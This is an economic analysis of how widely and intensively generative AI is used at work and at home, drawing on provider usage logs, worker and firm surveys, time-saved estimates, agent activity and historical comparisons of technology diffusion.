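On Claude.ai, 42% of conversations in February 2026 were personal and 12% were coursework, which leaves about 46% for work. The work share was the same in November, when coursework was higher and personal use lower. Computing and mathematical tasks made up 35% of conversations, although occupations in that category employ about 4% of American workers. Anthropic also reports that in 49% of jobs, people have used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. That figure counts every task that has appeared in any of Anthropic's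 samples so far, and does not measure how many workers use Claude for those tasks.

Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that work messages made up a steadily smaller share of use on personal ChatGPT accounts between July 2024 and December 2025. Work use may still have grown, but more slowly than personal use. Some of it may also have moved to company accounts or Codex, which the data exclude. Collab365's *OpenAI data shows ChatGPT shifts from questions to work* reports that people at work were more than twice as likely as people outside work to want ChatGPT to complete a task or produce something.

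Anthropic distinguishes automation, where Claude completes a task with little user input, from augmentation, where Claude and the user work together. In its September 2025 report, Anthropic classed 77% of business use through the API as automation, compared with about half of use on Claude.ai. The automated share of API use had fallen sharply by February 2026, although two API uses, automated sales outreach and automated trading, each at least doubled their share of traffic in three months. "Automation" here describes how someone hands over a request, so asking Claude to translate a document counts even if no company has automated a job.

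How much people delegate depends heavily on the product. The June report by Anthropic (2026) compares ordinary conversations with sessions in Claude Code, a tool in which Claude works as an agent and carries out many steps on its own. A typical conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt. On a five-point scale of autonomy, Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher overall, and about two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same tasks rather than choosing different ones. An index that counts messages from people would show this shift toward delegation as a fall in use.

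### Which countries use AI most

Microsoft's diffusion reports estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a given period. The estimates start from activity on more than a billion Windows devices, according to THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). Microsoft then adjusts them for each country's device mix, internet access and population (*Global AI adoption in 2025*).

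Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that the worldwide share of working-age people using AI rose from 16.3% to 17.8% in the first quarter of 2026. The share reached 18.8% in the second quarter, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), with 28.8% in the Global North, 16.2% in the Global South, and the gap still widening. The United Arab Emirates ranked first, Singapore second at 64.3%, and the United States 21st at 33.0%. The Thai news site RYT9 (2026) gives the Emirates' rate as 73.3%, while IT之家 gives 70.1%, which was the first-quarter figure.

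Microsoft's first-quarter estimate that 31.3% of working-age Americans use AI looks much too low. In February, Pew found that 38% of employed Americans used chatbots for tasks at work. About three-quarters of working-age Americans have jobs, so roughly 28% of the working-age population would be using AI at work. That leaves only three percentage points for everyone who uses it solely outside work, including students and people without jobs. In May, 62% of adults under 65 told the RPS that they used generative AI for some purpose.

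If Microsoft misses that many users in the US, its ranking of countries is doubtful too. Microsoft puts France close to 50%, far ahead of the US, while the seven-country survey by Bick and colleagues found less use at work in France than in the US. Changes within a country are safer to use than comparisons between countries, provided the adjustments stay the same.

Claude use has also become slightly more unequal between countries. The 20 countries that use it most per person accounted for 48% of population-adjusted use in February 2026, up from 45%. Within the US, the ten leading states' share fell from 40% to 38%, but the other states were catching up more slowly than before. Anthropic estimates that use per person would be about equal across states in five to nine years at the latest pace, compared with its earlier estimate of two to five years.

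### Asking workers about their own tasks

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, by the St. Louis Fed economist Alexander Bick with Adam Blandin, David Deming and Tyler Schumacher, uses survey answers, so it does not have to guess a person's job from a conversation. Respondents to the RPS typed in their job title, and software matched it to a standard occupation. The survey then showed them the ten most important tasks listed for that occupation in the government's database, and asked which of these they did and which they regularly used generative AI to help with. The average worker did 4.7 of the ten.

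A task's adoption rate is the share of people doing the task who use AI for it. The highest rate was 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information. Preparing research reports also had a rate of 61%, while driving vehicles and collecting biological specimens from patients had rates of zero. The economists call this pattern "widespread but shallow", since about two in five tasks had a rate above 20%, but fewer than 3% had a rate above 50%.

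The economists also tested exposure scores, which predict where AI could help by comparing its abilities with what jobs involve. A score from 2018 explained almost none of the differences in use between occupations, while the others explained between 5% and 53%. Using one of the better scores, they predicted that 54% of receptionists and information clerks would use AI, but only 8% did. Confidentiality rules, standard procedures and weak incentives may hold clerical workers back.

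The prediction for construction equipment operators was 20%, but the survey found 61%, which is hard to believe. The economists include occupations with as few as 20 respondents, and an operator who joins an online survey panel may be unusually interested in software.

Whether someone uses AI for a task depends more on the person than on the task. The task alone explains only 11% of the variation in AI use, while the task and the person together explain 44%. Age, education, sex and race account for little of that increase. The person may matter because learning to use AI for one task makes it easier to use for others. Workers who had used AI for at least six months used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in similar jobs.

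Enthusiasts might start using AI earlier and use it for more tasks, so the economists looked for differences in use that don't come from a worker's own enthusiasm. Some jobs include tasks for which many other people use AI. When having such tasks raised workers' AI use on all but one of their tasks by 10 percentage points, their use on the remaining task was 5.4 to 7.0 points higher. The estimate assumes that enthusiasts don't seek out jobs with such tasks. The economists could only partly check this, because people in the same detailed occupation have tasks too similar to compare. If the economists are right, AI will spread to more tasks as people gain experience, even without better models.

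### Why the logs disagree with the survey and each other

The economists grouped tasks into 332 categories and compared each category's share of all AI use in the survey with its share in conversations from ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. A correlation of 1 would mean that the shares in two datasets rise and fall together exactly.

| Datasets compared | Correlation of shares | Correlation of rankings |
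|---|---|---|
| Survey and ChatGPT | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Survey and Claude | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Survey and Copilot | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| ChatGPT and Claude | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| ChatGPT and Copilot | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Claude and Copilot | 0.08 | 0.62 |

The correlations between the datasets' task shares are all below 0.4. Their rankings of tasks are more similar, particularly among the three sets of logs, so much of the difference in shares comes from a few very large categories. "Edit written materials or documents" makes up 15.1% of ChatGPT use but 0.1% of AI use in the survey, and this category accounts for half of the total squared difference between the two.

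Far more people edit than these figures imply. Only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which the government's database lists editing as a task. For most others, editing is part of a larger task, such as drafting a legal document or preparing a report. A lawyer who uses AI to polish a contract would tell the survey they used it to draft legal documents, but a model given only the request to improve a paragraph would label it as editing. The same probably happens with designing computer systems, which is 16.7% of Claude use, and gathering information, which is 23.2% of Copilot use. The largest category in the survey, directing an organisation's operations, has only 4.1%.

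Logs also count conversations rather than people. Suppose 100 people write reports and 20 write code, and half of each group use AI. If each person's report takes one conversation and each person's code takes ten, the log will contain 50 conversations about reports and 100 about code. Coding then looks twice as common as report writing, even though the adoption rates are equal and five times as many people use AI for reports.

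Some of the disagreement may arise simply because the Claude data date from March 2025, before the survey began asking about tasks, and because each product attracts different users. Using 37 broad categories instead of 332 narrower ones raises the survey's correlation with both ChatGPT and Claude to 0.54, but its correlation with Copilot reaches only 0.21.

These errors matter most when researchers use logs to estimate how much each occupation uses AI and then check whether the occupations that use it heavily are losing jobs. If they attribute lawyers' and managers' conversations to editors, they will look for job losses in the wrong occupations. For example, managers were 23% of respondents to Anthropic's survey of Claude users, but management tasks were only 4% of sessions.

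The survey has limits too. It can't record the lawyer's editing as editing, and it counts someone who uses AI for a task every hour the same as someone who does so every week. Earlier waves asked about basic activities instead, and writing was the most common, as it is in OpenAI's data. Conversation logs may be the better source on what skills people use AI for, while the survey may be better on which jobs they use those skills for.

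### Non-users, other providers and agents

Logs record behaviour that people could not report accurately in a survey, such as how many rounds of correction a document took. They also show changes within hours. On 14 April 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, the share of Claude conversations about tax was eight times that of an average day in May. Logs can also show whether people get better results with practice. Users who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about four percentage points more often than newer users, after Anthropic adjusted for task, model, purpose and country. However, Claude itself judged success, and the sample no longer included people who had stopped using it.

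That last problem applies to logs generally. They contain no non-users, so they can't give an adoption rate. Bick and his co-authors show what this means for estimates of AI's effect on output. If every task takes about the same number of conversations, then

gain in productivity = share of all work tasks done with AI × average gain on those tasks.

Logs help estimate the average gain because they show the mix of tasks, but the share has to come from another source, such as a survey. Surveys can also cover people who use several companies' products, whereas Claude's logs can't distinguish a new AI user from someone who has switched from ChatGPT.

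Agents make it even harder to infer the number of users from the amount of use. Claude Code breaks a piece of programming into many smaller API calls, and Anthropic's index labels each call as a separate task, so one programmer's request can appear as many uses. By August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour its employees worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

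## How much work is done with AI where it has been adopted?

In the second quarter of 2026, generative AI assisted with 6.3% of American work hours and saved 2.2%, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. Both figures come from the RPS and are shares of all work hours, including those of people who don't use AI. That quarter, 39.2% of workers had used generative AI for their jobs in the past week, up from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024.

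### Turning answers into hours

Few people know how many minutes they spent using AI last week, so the RPS collects ranges. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) explains the method. Workers who used AI in the past week report whether they used it on one workday, more than one or every workday. They then report whether they actively used it on those days for less than 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four hours. Each pair of answers implies a minimum and a maximum, and the published series uses the midpoint.

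Someone who used AI on five workdays for 15 minutes to an hour a day used it for between 1.25 and 5 hours, which counts as about 3.1 hours. With ranges this wide, the 6.3% could be far from the true share even if everyone answered correctly. Figures for single groups of occupations are also noisy. In business and financial occupations, the measured share of hours assisted fell from 4.7% to 2.4% in early 2025 and rose to 5.2% a quarter later. Actual use surely didn't swing that much. The share was 8.4% in the second quarter of 2026.

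For time savings, the survey asks the same users how many additional hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI. The answers range from less than one hour to more than four, as Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) explain in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. Non-users count as zero, so all of the saved time belongs to the 39.2% who used AI that week. The unrounded saving is 2.17%, and the average per user is therefore

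2.17% ÷ 39.2% = 5.5% of working time,

or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. By the same method, AI assisted with 16% of a user's time, or 6.4 hours. Each assisted hour saved about 20 minutes, so a piece of work that took an hour with AI would have taken an hour and 20 minutes without it.

This arithmetic assumes that AI users work as many hours as everyone else. If they worked 10% more hours, they would do 41.5% of all work and save 5.2% of their time, so the assumption matters little. A more serious problem is that people have to guess how long their work would have taken without AI.

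The U.S. Census Bureau asked almost the same question in its household survey of March 2026, and published the full distribution.

| Time AI saved in the past week | Share of those who used AI at work that week |
|---|---|
| None; the work took longer | 3% |
| None | 10% |
| Less than one hour | 25% |
| One to two hours | 31% |
| Three to four hours | 15% |
| More than four hours | 15% |

The median user saved one to two hours. The mean depends on the average for the 15% of users who saved more than four hours. If they averaged six hours, the overall mean is about two hours, close to the RPS figure, and they account for nearly half of all the time saved. If they averaged ten, the overall mean is 2.6 hours and they account for more than half.

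The two surveys agree, which is reassuring about their samples, but both rely on the same kind of guess. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues put the productivity gain from AI at only 0.29% over three years, and saved time would not raise output if workers used it for longer breaks.

### Time saved per user has hardly changed

The share of workers using generative AI for their jobs and the share of hours saved have both risen since late 2024. The last row of the table divides the share of hours saved by the share of workers using AI. The result is lower than 5.5% because it spreads the saved time over everyone who uses AI for their job, including people who did not use it that week.

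| | Q4 2024 | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers using generative AI for their jobs | 31.0% | 32.7% | 35.1% | 37.4% | 40.7% | 43.4% | 45.2% |
| Work hours saved, all workers | 1.41% | 1.62% | 1.81% | 1.75% | 2.00% | 2.16% | 2.17% |
| Hours saved per user, as a share of working time | 4.5% | 4.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 5.0% | 4.8% |

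Over the whole period, the share of workers using AI rose by 46% and hours saved rose by 54%, so most of the growth in hours saved came from additional users. But in the third quarter of 2025, the share rose by 2.3 percentage points while hours saved fell slightly, and in the second quarter of 2026 it rose by 1.8 points while hours saved did not change. Some of this divergence is sampling error.

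The flat bottom row is surprising, because AI models improved greatly over those 18 months. The St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* reported an earlier RPS estimate that users saved 5.4% of their hours, or 2.2 hours a week, which is almost the same as the latest figure.

One possible reason is that newcomers bring down the average. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, by the same three economists, found that about 27% of workers used generative AI in a given week in late 2024. If the 12% who have joined since then save half as much time as the earlier users, the earlier users now save about 6.5% of their hours, a modest improvement. The survey's top answer of "more than four hours" may also hide growth among the heaviest users.

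Surveys differ on whether a growing share of AI users use it daily. In the RPS, 10% of workers used AI every workday in late 2024, which is 37% of those who used it in the past week. The equivalent share was 34% in November 2025, and it was also 34% in the Census Bureau's survey of March 2026. In Gallup's surveys, daily users rose from 22% of everyone who used AI at least a few times a year in mid-2025 to 26% in the first quarter of 2026 (based on the Gallup figures in The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work*, 2026) and 30% in August 2026. The August figure is the most recent of these, so use per person may have started to increase during 2026.

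Records from ChatGPT Enterprise, the OpenAI product that organisations buy for their staff, suggest much faster growth. According to *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), the text and code it produced, measured in tokens, rose about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organisations that were already customers in June 2025 it rose about fourfold, so they accounted for roughly half of the increase (3 of the 6 points, with June 2025 set at 1). The hours saved in the RPS rose by about a fifth over nearly the same period.

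Four times as many tokens does not necessarily mean four times as much work. More employees at the same firm may have started using the product, and the models may write longer answers. The customers are also unusually large. Among US public companies, the median adopter had 2,934 employees, compared with 424 for the median non-adopter. Use accelerated in early 2026 among all customers, whether they had signed up recently or two years earlier. If firms were only learning gradually, their use should have accelerated at different times. Chatterji and colleagues think something affected all customers together, and better models or new features are the obvious candidates.

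### Functions and tasks inside firms

Workers' hours don't measure how far a firm has built AI into its operations. The Census Bureau's winter supplement covered this, and in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney and colleagues analysed the answers from about 117,000 businesses.

Among firms using AI, 57% used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions on the Bureau's list. Sales and marketing was the most common (52%), followed by strategy and business development (45%). Distribution, production and sourcing were the least common. Most of these firms are small, and a firm with three employees may have few separate functions. The 57% would probably be lower if large firms were given more weight.

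Workers used generative AI for a similarly narrow range of tasks. Among firms whose staff used it, 85% reported using it for writing or editing, 50% for searching for information or technical help, and 47% for analysing documents. Sixty-five percent of firms limited its use to three or fewer tasks.

Most firms using AI (66%) used it only to assist people with their tasks. Another 25% combined this with replacing tasks or creating new ones, and the remaining 9% reported only replacement or new tasks. Bonney and colleagues found that 71% of the firms that had replaced tasks had replaced only a small number. Only 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced employment. Workers give a broadly similar account. *Half of employed AI users now use it for work*, a March 2026 survey by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that 27% of people who used AI for work said it had replaced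 some of their existing tasks and 21% said it had created new ones.

Bonney and colleagues also used regressions to compare firms that had integrated AI to different degrees. Firms performed better commercially if they used AI in more functions, used it for more worker tasks or had invested more in their operations to support it. Using AI in more functions and investing more were also associated with reductions in employment, but using it for more worker tasks was not once the researchers controlled for the other two.

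The difference between the two employment results is plausible. An employee who drafts emails with a chatbot still has a job to do, while a firm that rebuilds its customer service around AI may need fewer people. But correlations from a single survey can't establish that AI caused either the better performance or the job cuts. Successful firms have the money and management time to try new software, and firms that have already decided to cut staff may buy AI to help them manage with fewer people.

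There is good evidence that stronger firms adopt AI more readily. Chatterji and colleagues found that public companies were more likely to buy ChatGPT Enterprise in 2024–25 if they had built up more spending per employee on research, or on sales and administration, by 2021. ChatGPT did not exist in 2021, so it can't have caused the higher spending. Following the same firms before and after they adopt AI would be a better test of its effects, particularly if some got access earlier for reasons unrelated to their performance.

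### Work that agents do alone

The RPS question about time "actively using" AI made sense when using AI meant typing to a chatbot, but AI agents can work for hours after a short instruction. Suppose an analyst spends 10 minutes describing a job to an agent, the agent works on it for three hours, and the analyst then spends 20 minutes checking the result. The analyst has actively used AI for half an hour. If the same job used to take two hours of back-and-forth with a chatbot, switching to the agent reduces the hours assisted, even though AI now does more of the work.

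The question about time saved is a better measure because it covers the work rather than the time spent with the tool. But its top answer, "more than four hours", is too low to capture heavy delegation. If 1% of workers handed agents work that would have taken them an additional 40 hours a week, the share of hours saved would rise by one percentage point, nearly half of the current total. A survey that counted the top answer as five hours would record an increase of about 0.1 points.

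Other surveys have similar limits. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), a monthly survey that began in October, asks on how many of the past seven days people used AI, with "5 or more days" as the top answer. It defines an "AI service" as a consumer product such as ChatGPT or Claude. An agent inside a company's own software doesn't fit that description well, so some of its users may not count it.

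Asking workers directly about delegation is a better way to measure how much work AI does. In July 2026, Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked 1,106 employed Americans, recruited from randomly chosen addresses, about ten common work tasks. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports that 20% said AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to hand to a coworker or contractor. The most common such task was analysing data, reported by 7.1% of respondents.

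AI did only part of the work in most cases. It did most or all of the task for 10% of people who design computer systems or software, and for less than 7% of those doing any other task. Workers were more likely to report saving time when AI did most of a task (53%) than when it did part of it (37%). But people may hand over the tasks that AI already does well, so handing over more of their other tasks might not save as much time. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before, whether AI did part or nearly all of the work. Some may take longer because people now do them more thoroughly.

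The most detailed measurements of delegated work come from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) used an AI model to estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request. Among people with personal accounts, the share who made at least one request estimated to take a person more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. The sample covers only users who let OpenAI train on their data. More frequent use raises the share, since one large request is enough to count, but it is unlikely to explain all of a twelvefold increase in five months.

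Johnston and colleagues also measured how long agents ran. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex had it running for 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, employees had recently averaged about 71 hours of agent work a day, which requires running several agents at once. Running time is a poor measure of output because a slow agent scores higher than a fast one doing the same job.

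In the week to 11 June, about two-thirds of Codex users outside OpenAI never had two agents working at the same time, compared with 11% of users at OpenAI. OpenAI's staff have no limits on how much AI they use, and many of them build it. Other workplaces may come to use agents in the same way, or the staff's habits may partly reflect how unusual OpenAI is as an employer. Johnston and colleagues expect counts of users, chats and messages to become less informative as more people use agents. They suggest tracking the size of delegated tasks, how long agents run, how many work at once and what they produce.

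### How concentrated heavy use is

A small share of users already accounts for much of AI's output. Johnston and colleagues compared the number of Codex users with the share of tokens Codex generates.

| Users of ChatGPT or Codex, 28 days to mid-June 2026 | Share who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisations' accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% |
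| OpenAI employees | nearly all | 99.8% |

At organisations, the 17.3% of users who used Codex generated at least eight times as many tokens per person as the other users. On personal accounts, Codex users generated about 20 times as many. Agents produce a lot of intermediate text that nobody reads, so the gap in useful work is probably smaller.

Because use is so concentrated, averaging over users gives a very different result from averaging over tokens. The average engineer at these organisations produced 26.8% of their tokens with Codex, but Codex produced 88.3% of all engineers' tokens. For legal staff, the figures were 1.9% and 17.6%. For a forecaster, the 1.9% is more relevant to how most lawyers work, and the 17.6% to how much of lawyers' AI output comes from agents.

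Who counts as a heavy user also depends on the measure. In ChatGPT Enterprise, early-career workers and trainees send eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user at the same firm, while managers and executives send fewer than average. Gallup found that senior leaders use AI more often than other employees. Both can be true because Gallup's figures include employees who never use AI, and a leader who opens a chatbot every day may send only a couple of messages. Larger companies are more likely to buy ChatGPT Enterprise but use it less per employee, which a count of adopting firms would not show.

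Surveys of workers measure the top of this distribution poorly. An RPS wave covers about 3,500 workers, so only about 35 are in the top 1%. Its highest answer option also groups someone who saves five hours a week with someone whose agents work around the clock. If agents begin to do a large share of some people's jobs, company records will probably show it well before the national average of hours saved does.

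## Is AI spreading faster than earlier technologies?

AI is spreading much faster than electricity or the personal computer did. Its lead over the internet and social media is smaller and comes mostly from its first two years. All these comparisons measure how many people or firms use a technology, and in the past heavy use came much later than first use.

### The S-curve

Use of a new technology tends to grow slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again once few potential users remain. The usual formula for this S-shape is the logistic curve:

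A(t) = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here A(t) is the share of firms using the technology at time t, in years, and e is about 2.718. K is the ceiling, the share of firms that will eventually use the technology, which depends on how many have work it can do at a price worth paying. The midpoint, m, is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling and grows fastest. The growth rate, r, determines how quickly the remaining firms adopt. If r is 0.5, the ratio of current users to future adopters is multiplied by e^0.5, or about 1.65, each year.

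The formula can be rearranged into a straight line:

ln(A ÷ (K − A)) = r(t − m)

Two readings and an assumed ceiling are therefore enough to calculate the other two numbers. The Census files reproduced by Kent Applied put the BTOS rate at 17.3% in the two weeks ending 16 November 2025 and 24.6% in the two weeks ending 4 October 2026. The readings are 0.88 years apart and come from the same question.

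If every firm will eventually use AI, K is 100%. The left-hand side is then ln(17.3 ÷ 82.7) = −1.56 for the first reading and ln(24.6 ÷ 75.4) = −1.12 for the second. It rose by 0.44 in 0.88 years, so r is 0.50. At that rate, the left-hand side would reach zero 1.12 ÷ 0.50 = 2.2 years after the second reading, so half of all firms would be using AI around the end of 2028.

If only half of firms will ever use AI, the same two readings give −0.64 and −0.03, and the curve passes its midpoint, 25% of firms, in October 2026.

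| Assumed ceiling | Growth rate | Midpoint | October 2027 | October 2028 | October 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | October 2026 | 33% | 40% | 47% |
| 75% | 0.55 | January 2028 | 34% | 45% | 61% |
| 100% | 0.50 | December 2028 | 35% | 47% | 71% |

All three curves pass through both readings exactly, so the readings can't show which ceiling is right. Another year of data would hardly help, because the highest and lowest curves are only two percentage points apart in October 2027, though the gap grows to 24 points by 2030. The measured rate can't reach 100% while some firms answer "don't know".

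A more basic problem is that growth sped up in the waves between the two readings. Averaged over full rounds of the six panels, the rate grew by 6%, then 10%, then 12% from one round to the next. On a logistic curve, percentage growth has to fall over time, whatever the ceiling, so no logistic curve fits 2026 well. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% reaches its halfway point in early 2031 if fitted to the first two rounds, and in mid-2028 if fitted to the last two. The projection moved by two and a half years within six months, which makes it too unstable to rely on much in a forecast.

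### AI, computers and the internet at the same age

The RPS question about AI at work is modeled on an official question about computers from October 1984, so the two technologies can be compared directly. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming count years from the first mass-market product for computers (the IBM PC, August 1981) and for generative AI (ChatGPT, November 2022). For the internet, they count from April 1995, when the US government's NSFNET closed and commercial traffic took over.

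The economists first found that generative AI and the PC had spread at similar rates at work. About 25% of workers used a computer in 1984, three years after the IBM PC came out, and 27% used generative AI in late 2024, two years after ChatGPT did. In October 2025, their working paper still described adoption at work as being as fast as the PC's, but the journal version, also based on data from late 2024, calls it faster. They have also revised the 2024 figures upward, to between 31% and 33%.

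Newer data show generative AI further ahead. At the start of 2026, ChatGPT was as old as the IBM PC had been in October 1984, and 43% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Counting use anywhere, including at home, adoption at that point was 20% for computers and 58% for generative AI. The internet reached 20% after two years, about 40% after five and 60% after seven. Generative AI passed 60% after three and a half years. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* puts it at 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. The early internet figures cover people of all ages and the AI figures only those aged 18 to 64, which makes AI's lead look somewhat larger than it is.

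The starting dates are debatable, and the economists chose theirs partly by asking ChatGPT when each technology's first mass-market product appeared. Three popular home computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977. Counting from that year, computers had been on the market for seven years by 1984, which widens AI's lead. The 1984 question also asked about any computer, so it would have counted a bank clerk using a terminal connected to a mainframe, which overstates PC adoption.

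Generative AI would still have spread faster than computers did at work even if we dated its start several years before ChatGPT. Goldschlag cites Census figures showing that computer use at work rose from 24.6% of employed adults in 1984 to 49.8% in 1997. A straight line between the two reaches 45%, the current rate for generative AI, in about 1995, 14 years after the IBM PC. AI would have taken as long only if it had launched in 2012. If computer use grew faster in the 1980s than in the 1990s, that date might be 2014 or 2015, still long before anyone could buy a product like ChatGPT.

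### The advantage of existing devices

A more serious objection is that AI was much easier to start using. An office or family that wanted a computer in 1984 had to buy an expensive machine, and the internet later required a modem and a subscription. ChatGPT had a free version and worked on devices people already owned. By 2022, about 97% of Americans aged 18 to 64 lived in a household with internet access.

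The 2024 data suggest that the cost of buying a computer mattered a lot. Outside work, where people had to buy their own computers, 34% used generative AI, compared with 5% who used computers when they were about as new. At work, where employers bought the computers, adoption of the two technologies was nearly equal. Bick and his co-authors point out that equal adoption at work doesn't imply equal benefits, because people will try a free tool for a much smaller gain than would justify buying a computer.

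Other services that ran on existing devices are a fairer comparison. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, years faster than Instagram or Netflix, according to Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*. But a single app's early growth is a poor guide to how fast the technology as a whole is spreading. Another way to compare technologies is by their logistic growth rates, which don't depend on the starting date. The rates below assume an adoption ceiling of 100% for every technology.

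| Technology | What the share measures | Rise | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | Adults | 5% to 40%, 2005 to 2010 | 0.51 |
| AI | US firms (BTOS) | 17.3% to 24.6%, November 2025 to October 2026 | 0.50 |
| Generative AI, any purpose | US adults under 65 (RPS) | 44.6% to 61.8%, August 2024 to May 2026 | 0.40 |
| Internet | US population | 20% to 60%, 1997 to 2002 | 0.36 |
| Generative AI at work | US workers (RPS) | 33.3% to 45.2%, August 2024 to May 2026 | 0.29 |
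| Electricity | Manufacturing horsepower | 9% to 53%, 1909 to 1929 | 0.12 |
| Computers at work | US workers | 24.6% to 49.8%, 1984 to 1997 | 0.09 |

Use of generative AI at work is growing about three times as fast as use of computers at work did. Use for any purpose is growing only slightly faster than internet use did around 2000, and more slowly than social media use did. Generative AI therefore spread unusually fast mostly in its first two years, when use rose from almost nothing to 45% of adults under 65. Free access could explain much of that early growth. The figures for social media and electricity come from Goldschlag, who cites the economists Goldin and Katz for electricity.

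AI use is growing about as fast among firms as social media use did among adults. Free access alone is a weaker explanation here, since a firm usually has to make a decision before it counts as a user. But the BTOS counts any firm that used AI even once in two weeks, and its growth rate is based on less than a year of data.

### How long technologies used to take

Economists have measured the delay between a technology's invention and its adoption in far more cases than these. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated it for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention (47 in a 2008 draft). *How do new technologies diffuse*, a later World Intellectual Property Organization paper, extended the work to 31 technologies, including newer digital and energy ones, and found an average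 of 41 years.

The 45-year average delay covers poor countries as well as rich ones, and the delay has been shrinking, so it would be a mistake to add 45 years to 2022 and expect AI to arrive in 2067. Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, reports that countries that were behind in using a technology caught up three times as fast if it dated from after 1925. Given this history, we should expect AI to spread faster than electricity did, even if there is nothing special about AI.

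The 45 years also measure only when a technology arrives in a country. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) separates that lag from how intensively a country uses the technology in the long run. Across 25 technologies and 139 countries, the gap in lags between rich and poor countries narrowed over two centuries, while the gap in intensity of use widened. Chatbots fit the trend toward shorter lags well, since much of the world could access ChatGPT within months of its release.

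Including how much each adopter uses a technology (the intensive margin) also changes the shape of the curve. Comin and colleagues found that technologies then do not spread in a logistic way. The share of households with electricity, for example, must level off at or below 100%, but the electricity each household uses can keep growing for decades as people buy refrigerators, washing machines and air conditioners.

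The same problem affects any projection of how much work people do with AI. Generative AI saved 2.2% of American work hours in the second quarter of 2026, a share that had risen by 54% in 18 months. At that growth rate, it would reach 10% in the second half of 2031, nearly three years after half of firms would be using AI according to the logistic curve with a 100% ceiling. The 2031 date could be far too late if agents take over whole tasks, or too early if the easiest savings came first. We can't tell which is more likely from an S-curve fitted to the number of users.

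### The electric motor in the factory

*The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, is the best-known account of a long gap between a technology's first use and its intensive use. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, usually mounted near the ceiling, and belts connected the shaft to the machines below. Every machine had to stand where a belt could reach it, and the whole shaft had to turn even if only one machine was needed. Factories often had several storeys to keep the machines close to the engine.

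Many factories first used electricity by replacing the steam engine with a large electric motor and keeping the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but left the work much as it was. The larger gains came when factories fitted a separate motor to each machine. Managers could then arrange machines in the order the work required, switch off the ones they weren't using and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. Removing the shafts also made room for overhead cranes and better lighting.

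These changes were slow because they needed new buildings, and companies had little reason to demolish steam-era factories that still worked. Engineers and architects also had to learn to design the new factories. American manufacturing productivity rose sharply only in the 1920s, about four decades after the first central power stations opened.

Goldschlag's figures fit this account. Electric motors took 45 years from their first use in a factory to reach 78% of capacity. CCIA's *Survey of Product Impact in the Connected Economy* (2025) counts from the opening of New York's Pearl Street power station in 1882 and finds that electricity took about three decades to reach 10% of American households and about four to reach a third. Industrial robots spread even more slowly. The first one went into use in 1961, and 60 years later only 12% of American manufacturing establishments used any.

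In the winter of 2025–26, most American firms that used AI used it only to assist people with their tasks, much as early electrified factories replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the belts. By David's account, a firm at this stage should expect small gains, so the small gains that executives report are weak evidence about what AI could do after a redesign. They also aren't evidence that a redesign would bring larger gains, since many technologies never led to one.

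### Is history the right guide?

In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), Tyler Cowen observes that new technologies usually spread more slowly than even the most sophisticated observers expect. He believes AI will spread faster than electricity, which arguably took up to forty years, but that the history should still lower people's expectations. He is optimistic about the models themselves, but thinks the organisations that have to use them will slow adoption. Much of the economy, he argues, consists of government or government-subsidised sectors that change slowly, such as universities.

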